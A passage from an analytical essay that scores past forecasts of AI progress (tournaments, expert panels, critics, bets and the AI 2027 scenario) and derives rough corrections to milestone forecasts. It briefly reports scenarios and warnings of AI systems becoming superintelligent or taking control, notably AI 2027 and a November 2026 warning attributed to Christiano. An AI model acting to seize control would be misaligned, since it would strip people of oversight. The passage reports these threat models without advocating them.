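| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups' spending forecasts were far too low. Planned Obsolescence reports that both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. The State of AI Report's review of its own forecasts implies that somebody had already spent more than $1 billion on a training run by 2026.

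Specialists and generalists were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that had an answer by then, on climate, weapons and disease as well as AI, so these results don't show that specialists forecast better in general. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

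Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. It is therefore sensible to start an AI milestone forecast from the trend and ask for a reason before departing from it, even when the forecaster is a superforecaster.

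Forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. These are only two cases, but both involve building physical equipment, as the household robot does.

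*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. The XPT gives little support for that use, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy may still help in judging capability forecasts to 2030, which are much closer to the questions the XPT scored. But Ana couldn't use a good record on benchmarks to decide whose views on the distant future to trust.

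### A good year for benchmark forecasts

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, gives these results:

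| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
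| Americans calling computers or technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of 24%, while the survey was running, which helped the people who answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that, among people who answered before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 had already been passed by the end of 2024. Those who answered later knew that the score had jumped from 2% to 24%, and only had to forecast the rise from 24% to 41%.

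AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) noted by May that a model had passed the median human expert on RE-Bench when both had 32 hours. The year-end forecast of 1.1 may have been less accurate than the reported score of 1.13 suggests, because that score covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Public concern rose much less than respondents expected.

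The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings for several dangerous capabilities. The median respondent put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

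Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is distant, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing. LeCun doubts this too, so accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence against him.

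### The LEAP panel and FrontierMath

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The public expected 27%, 38% and 50%.

The forecast for 2025 was reasonable. Experts also gave a range they thought had an even chance of containing the result. The median range for 2025 was 23% to 41%, which just includes the actual score of 40.7%. The longer-term forecasts did much worse. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, already above the 93% at the top of the median expert's range for 2030. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

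Coding scores overtook the panel's forecasts even sooner. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and earlier models had together solved three. For a model that solves five of 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 58%. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be three more problems on a set of that size. The panel was too cautious, but the test is too small to establish by how much.

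In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for 80% success instead of 50%. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was still below the expert and superforecaster medians, but more than seven months of the year remained. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, as the 50% horizon has since 2023, it would pass eight hours in November 2026.

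The panel's mathematics milestone also arrived early. In *LEAP's Wave 2 (2025)*, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and a quarter above 81%. With a constant yearly chance, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about a year after the survey. Forecasters asked much closer to the event did little better. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

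LEAP has no robotics results to compare with these. Its question about driverless taxis is a little closer to the household robot, because cars also have to deal with the physical world. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 and superforecasters expected 8%, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. The panelists with low forecasts cited snow and ice, the work of adapting a system to each new city, and a long history of overpromising. The 2030 result will be better evidence about the household robot than another score on a mathematics test.

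### Narrow ranges and bold predictions

Forecasters can be overconfident without favouring fast or slow progress. Carlini (2025) reports on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, for which his readers gave ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. On one question, about the share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Readers could have entered 0% to 100%, but hardly anyone gave a range that wide.

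This test works before the results are known. If no possible answer would fall within more than half of the respondents' ranges, at least half of the respondents must be wrong, although they allowed for only a 10% chance of error. Carlini found similar overconfidence across the survey, among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought LLMs would never be useful. His readers may be unusual, but their answers show that moving every forecast earlier wouldn't be enough. The ranges also need to be wider. On one question, respondents were nearly certain that Transformers would dominate in 2027 but highly confident that they wouldn't in 2030.

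The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them a year later. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits (48%), 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partial success as half raises the hit rate to 57%. The report's writers grade their own predictions, although they publish their reasons. They also pick striking events and give no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the hit rate whether they were calibrated.

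In several of these misses, the writers predicted faster change than occurred. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. In 2023 they predicted a training run costing over $1 billion, which also happened later than they predicted. Their half-credit score was 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had only four predictions each.

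Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people known for forecasting AI well earned their reputations on technical questions, where taking a steady trend seriously often worked, and did worse on politics and culture. This matters for any milestone that also depends on customers or governments.

### Which groups were furthest out

Todd compared forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. If leaders said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

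Todd scored himself too. Three of his five formal forecasts have so far fallen within his ranges, and the other two were much too slow. In August 2025 he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He calls himself more bullish than most, which is true of his 2030 forecast, but his 2026 forecast was apparently more cautious than the panel's, since a straight line between the median expert's forecasts for 2025 and 2027 reaches 43% at the end of 2026. His revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

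The comparison is useful, but Todd selected the forecasts himself, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Other selections are less one-sided. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which its author judged mostly false, and a forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year. A study published by Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no evidence of bias in either direction. But it used the crowd's last forecasts before each question closed, so it is weaker evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

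| Type of question | Group | Time ahead | Forecast | Result | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Hypermind forecasters | 9–10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest respondents | 1 year | 40% | 40.7% | As expected |
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts | 5 months | 31% | 40.7% | Somewhat faster |
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts | 5 years | 75% in 2030 | 94% in 2026 | Much faster |
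| FrontierMath | LEAP public | 5 years | 50% in 2030 | 94% in 2026 | Much faster |
| Olympiad gold | XPT experts | 3 years | 8.6% chance | happened | Faster |
| Olympiad gold | XPT superforecasters | 3 years | 2.3% chance | happened | Much faster |
| Hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 1 year | 14% in 2026 | at least 33% | Faster |
| Altered pictures | Hypermind forecasters | 9–10 months | 70.4% | lower | Slower |
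| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest respondents | 1 year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| Public concern | AI Digest respondents | 1 year | 2% | 0.6% | Slower |
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | XPT experts | 2 years | $3.50 | $7.50 | Slower |

The largest errors in the table, which does not cover robotics, were in forecasts about mathematics and coding made several years ahead. Forecasts of a year or less were sometimes close, but only when the forecasters knew the latest results.

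### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Todd put his own early misses down to expecting a return to the older, slower trend and to misreading percentages. The LEAP experts' forecasts for FrontierMath allow a test of both explanations. A model from June 2024 scored about 1%, and the best score by April 2025, which the panelists saw, was 19%. Extending that rise gives:

| FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2027 |
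|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 34% | 50% | 77% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 77% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Median expert's forecast | 31% | | 55% |
| Actual best score | 41% | 94% | |

The experts' forecast for 2025 was close to a straight-line projection in percentages, and so was the actual result. A projection in log-odds would have been much worse for that date but better for September 2026. The experts' forecast for 2027 was 22 points below the straight line, so they expected progress to slow, and misreading the scale can't fully explain their caution.

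The panelists' written reasons support this. Some thought the fastest progress was over, and others doubted that LLMs could do advanced mathematics at all. One mathematician called LLMs "linguistic pattern-replication machines" that lacked the creativity the subject requires. These panelists assumed that a version of the sceptics' claim was right, and their forecasts for mathematics were badly wrong. Those errors don't count against LeCun's version of the claim, because it exempts mathematics.

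Reversion to an older trend doesn't explain the revenue forecasts well either. Todd's explanation fits his own forecasts, but many AI Digest respondents extended the recent growth rate and were still too low because revenue then grew faster.

A habit of expecting little change is a better-supported explanation for the low probabilities that superforecasters gave on AI benchmarks. The habit usually helps with geopolitical questions, on which superforecasters earned their reputations, and the no-change rule did well across the XPT. But they seem able to set it aside. When LEAP repeated a question about AI's importance in 2040 after nine months, superforecasters raised their average answer by 0.39 on a ten-point scale and experts by 0.20. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

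Poor incentives may have made some forecasts worse. Steinhardt's prize pools covered four years of forecasts. LEAP experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and Todd describes his answers as rushed. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT says he withdrew from the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, so tournaments can lose the best-informed people. Steinhardt thinks formal forecasts with even small rewards are better than experts' casual remarks. But Samotsvety was well paid and still missed by a lot. Poor incentives could explain why forecasters were careless, but not why careless forecasters would mostly underestimate progress.

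### When one surprise counts many times

Some experts Alexander consulted don't think these failures show a problem. Good forecasters can miss many questions in the same direction if one cause, such as an unexpectedly effective way of training models, drives all the answers.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast year, in which each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of arriving, and an 80% chance to an ordinary year, in which each has a 10% chance. The right forecast for every milestone is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If the milestones were independent, at least eight would arrive about once in 1,800 years. Because they all depend on whether the year is fast, this happens nearly one year in five, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would look badly wrong about that often.

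How strongly the XPT's four AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on how closely those results were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 for all four outcomes and the experts' to 1 in 500, favouring the experts by a factor of 65. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chances would be 1 in 43 and 1 in 12, and the factor would fall to 3.7. The true factor is somewhere between, and probably well below 65, because better language models contributed to all four results.

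Statisticians express the same point as an *effective sample size*. If each pair of n forecast errors has correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 2.0. Adding more benchmarks from the same boom hardly helps.

Correlation excuses many misses made at the same time, but it is a weaker excuse for repeating the mistake the next year. A forecaster who has seen nine of ten milestones arrive knows that the year was fast, and should expect more milestones the next year if the cause persists. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how hard it can be for forecasts to catch up. By the summer, Cotra thought that AI had overturned both her January forecast for time horizons and her prediction that it couldn't get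 a paper into a top mathematics journal, though she later found the second case more ambiguous.

By a rough count, there were three large surprises in the five years from 2022 to 2026: the jump in language models' abilities in 2022, reasoning models in late 2024, and mathematics in 2026. If each year had an independent 20% chance of being fast, the probability of three or more fast years out of five would be about 6%. The Bayes factor for a 50% chance over a 20% chance is about 6. This is decent evidence that forecasters should have expected fast years more often, but it is much weaker than a list of dozens of missed benchmarks suggests. Deciding afterwards what counts as a surprise can also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

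### How far to correct a forecast

The most striking misses suggest that forecasts should be moved much earlier, but not all forecasts erred in that direction. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to score a little over 50% on MATH by June 2025, nearly four years later, but it did so in about ten months. LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath after some 65 months, but it passed that score within about 14. Both forecast waits were at least four and a half times as long as the actual ones. The AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was on time, and several State of AI predictions came true later than forecast.

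A factor of four and a half would therefore be too much. Giving equal weight to errors of that size and to forecasts that were on time, and averaging on a logarithmic scale, gives √(4.5 × 1), or about 2. For a milestone in mathematics or coding more than a year away, Ana could reasonably halve the waiting time that a panel expects. If the milestone has a steady yearly chance of arriving, that turns a probability p into

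1 − (1 − p)²

so a panel's 20% becomes 36%, and its 60% becomes 84%. The correction would have raised the implied first-year chance of a Millennium solution from 6% to about 11%, which would still have left OpenAI's announcement a surprise.

She shouldn't apply it to a one-year forecast by people who know the latest scores, or to questions about public opinion and policy. She also shouldn't apply it to the household robot, because the only physical technologies these exercises have scored are the XPT's hydrogen and carbon capture, and forecasters expected too much of both.

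The correction also applies to fewer milestones if we suppose that LeCun is right, because it comes entirely from years in which LLMs kept improving. Ana can still use it for mathematics. For a milestone that requires broad human-level ability from an LLM, doubling the yearly chance until 2030 would assume that the boom continues, and she has agreed to suppose that it doesn't.

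## What the rival camps predicted and what happened

Unlike most people who answered the surveys or entered the tournaments, the rival camps have their own research approaches to defend. So the dates they predicted also test whether a firm view about the right approach helps people forecast when a milestone will arrive.

### Four predictions for 1968

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had turned to computing, predicted to a meeting of operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They thought intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by rules, with rules of thumb to keep the search for an answer short. They had some evidence, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

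| Prediction for the next ten years | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, though people had posed it |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Disputed |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | No |

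Chess took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted. Deep Blue won by searching some 200 million positions a second and judging them with largely hand-written rules, and the theorem prover EQP was also a symbolic program. Simon and Newell's approach eventually worked on both problems, but their predictions were about three decades too early.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on having a body and on a sense of what matters in a situation, rather than on explicit rules, and that nobody can write this sense down in full. Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic methods. Decades of work on hand-written rules never produced ordinary common sense, and the systems that now hold conversations learned from examples. His point about bodies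 looks weaker, because those systems don't have bodies.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He believed that strong players notice the promising part of the board before they calculate anything, and he doubted that a program could get far by counting out moves. In 1967 he lost a game to MacHack, a program from MIT, and thirty years later a program that counted out moves beat the world champion. Dreyfus insisted that he had only described the programs of his day. That may be an accurate reading of what he wrote, but if so, he made no forecast about chess that anyone could score.

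### What LeCun said text could not teach

LeCun made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became, even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answered such questions correctly. Transcripts of the podcast existed by then, but they can't explain correct answers about other objects and surfaces. The claim was wrong as he stated it, but GPT-4's answers don't refute his more cautious point that describing a push is much easier than carrying a wet plate across a kitchen.

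In talks around 2023 he also gave a mathematical reason for expecting LLMs to fail. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, the formula gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. It assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens, correct mistakes along the way, and often do better when they write more. LeCun had also said that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign, and it is debatable whether reasoning training was one.

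His January 2025 forecast, that LLMs would lose their central place in three to five years, has a clearer deadline. In December 2026 they are still central, but this is hardly evidence against him, because three years won't have passed until January 2028. If LLMs are still central to the leading systems in January 2030, he will have been wrong about the date, though he could still be right that they fall short of human-level intelligence.

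### Marcus's record and his wager with Brundage

Gary Marcus has published more dated predictions than most critics, and many of them came true. In March 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance that year, price wars and no robust fix for *hallucination*, in which a model outputs invented facts. Only "no massive advance" is in real doubt, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. For 2025 he predicted no AGI, unreliable agents and no humanoid robot remotely as capable as the housekeeper in *The Jetsons*. He was right about AGI and the robot, and mostly right about the agents.

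Marcus deserves credit for these predictions, since some company leaders were promising the opposite. But several of them say that something won't happen within twelve months, and a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually get those right. Marcus did much worse when he predicted the field's direction without giving a date, as in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT.

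The best test of Marcus's view is a bet that is still open. He made it at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The tasks include following a new film and its plot twists, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning any published proof into a form that software can check.

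At those odds Brundage needs a 10/11 (91%) chance of winning to break even. That is a demanding threshold because three of the tasks require Pulitzer-caliber books, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery. If the judges reject all three, he loses even if AI does the other seven. The judges might accept the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as the discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

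The wager's outcome would also provide little evidence about which methods work, because any AI system counts. If a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic reasoning did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet even though his preferred approach had succeeded.

### Two forecasts of a plateau

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis posted a "bear case" on the forum LessWrong. He expected reinforcement learning to turn LLMs into reliable tools for particular tasks, but not to generalise much beyond areas with easily checked answers. He thought somebody would find a different route to AGI, probably in the 2030s. So far progress has been uneven in roughly the way he described, with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, advancing fastest. But if most AI research also turns out to be easy to check, LLMs could help to build their successors well before his date.

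In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) made a longer list of predictions with a firm deadline, the end of 2027. He thinks LLMs are good at "shallow" thinking, meaning recall and step-by-step processing, and terrible at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. He blames their design, because GPT-3 passed information through only 96 layers for each token and a model can't take back a token it has written. Competition mathematics didn't impress him, because he thought a model that had seen millions of similar problems could manage with shallow thinking alone.

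On that theory, Lunt predicted that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, except by accident. This prediction has already failed, because a model produced the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 with no store of similar solutions to recall. Lunt also expected general agreement by the end of 2027 that LLMs were levelling off, which looks unlikely.

Other predictions of his are holding up. Humanoid robots are still not useful outside demonstrations, and AI now stays on task much longer without supervision, as he expected. A critic who ranked tasks by his theory would have ranked robotics correctly but research mathematics incorrectly.

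### When AI writes 90% of the code

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. He expected models to keep improving quickly with scale and further training. Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Infobae (October 2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month.

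If Anthropic passed 90% only then, it took 18 months, three to six times as long as he had predicted. It may have passed that mark earlier. He didn't specify whose code he meant, and his own company is the easiest place for the prediction to come true. If he meant code everywhere, the forecast was further off. Todd's rule of thumb stretches a leader's six months to as many as 18, so the Anthropic figure would be at its upper limit.

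Amodei was too early, but dismissing him and planning for little change would have been a worse mistake. His January 2026 forecast that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years is still unresolved.

### AI 2027 and its graders

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year with events:

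| | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland combined the quantitative predictions into a single measure of pace and found that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

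That number depends on how Lifland combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and he reasonably didn't want those to dominate. Even the record on time horizons is ambiguous. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally displayed, which contained an error.

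Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to 70–90% by August. They had dropped the old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from leaving out a badly wrong prediction. They said their biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they think they would have heard if this had happened.

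The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of its predicted pace, events would take 32 months to reach the point it predicted for the start of 2027, arriving there in December 2027. At 75%, they would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Both dates assume that a group that was right about the early part of the scenario is also right about the later part, where its strangest events occur.

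For a story with so many specific dates, this is a good record. Still, the scenario wasn't its authors' best guess about timing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when it appeared, and the group's forecasts have swung a long way since:

- **December 2025:** a new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports.
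- **April 2026:** Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- **November 2026:** all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The last change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this multiplier is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With the same 80% share, that range gives a multiplier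 between 1.2 and 2.4, so the five-month lead is very uncertain.

These forecasters kept much the same view of how AI would advance, but their dates moved by years within twelve months. They used that view to decide what to measure and based their dates on the measurements, so the dates changed when the measurements did.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of another fast-scaling forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which expected AGI by 2027. Three predictions are on track, one is clearly wrong (that open models would fade), two are open and two are too early to grade.

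### Yudkowsky and Christiano on Olympiad gold

Critics and believers seldom put numbers on the same event, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano did. Both work on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects abrupt jumps in capability, while Christiano expected smoother progress. They argued about this in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the one clear disagreement they found. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as 16%.

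In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had told traders on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. He confirmed the result, so their market resolved to yes that December.

The Bayes factor depends on the outcome:

- **gold:** 16/8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour
- **no gold:** 92/84 = 1.1 in Christiano's favour

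Christiano expressed these in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor. Yudkowsky gets one bit for a win, and Christiano gets about an eighth of a bit for the more likely result. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of 67%.

One bit is little evidence, since Yudkowsky would need more than four independent wins of that size to reach odds of 20 to 1. He expected to win only 16% of the time. A win adds 1 bit and a loss subtracts 0.13, so if his probabilities are right, each such question yields an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, he would need almost 90 questions.

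Even one bit may overstate how much the result favors Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that neither man had thought carefully about the question, and that they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They disagreed about how predictable progress is, so the result is almost no evidence about whether LLMs are the right approach. Yudkowsky's 16% was also better than Christiano's 8% but still not a good forecast. When Christiano posted, traders in the play-money market put the chance at 58%, and one of them bet it down to 40%, which is still 2.5 times Yudkowsky's figure. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.3%, which was worse than either man's forecast.

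Luck affected the result too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had solved. With a slightly harder fifth problem, both models could have missed gold despite being just as capable.

A second forecast by Christiano shows how much wording can matter. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. That usually meant problem 6, but he specified in 2022 that problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which nearly all the human contestants failed to solve, but not problem 3. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems. The event Christiano had forecast therefore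 didn't happen, partly because of his tie-break rule.

He had also said that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which means he thought gold was twice as likely if such AI was coming by then as if it was not. By November 2026, after much more evidence, he was warning that AI systems might take control within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

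### The 2022 bet on seven milestones

In April 2022 someone posted that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their favour. One person took the first bet, for $500 a side. Another took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

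| Milestone | By the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Probable |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using 10³⁰ operations | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes |
| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a coding test | Unclear |
| Olympiad gold | Yes |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No |

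Two were enough to settle the 2026 bet, but Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, without waiting for that. Barnett (2023) wrote that any win would probably be on a technicality, and that such a win wouldn't interest him.

In explaining his loss, he said that months after making the bet he downloaded MATH and found that many of its problems were routine exercises, some of which an ordinary calculator program could solve. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look so hard, came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an old, small model. On training costs, extending the trend would have warned him. He thought he had reasoned badly about almost every item except the dishes. His bad forecasts therefore came partly from general scepticism and partly from trusting the tests' reputation without examining their contents.

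But the terms were a poor match for the dispute. Someone who gave the danger a 30% chance had no reason to take a bet that needed a 50% chance of two milestones, let alone the 2030 bet, which needed 75%. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at three to one he needed only a 25% chance of winning, so the two sides could have disagreed only over whether the chance of the milestones was 74% or 76%. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to want money that arrives after it. The fact that few people accepted is therefore weak evidence of what people believed. Losing didn't change Barnett's mind. In 2023 his median date for AI radically transforming human life was still 2047, because he thought that doing well on tests was a long way from changing the economy.

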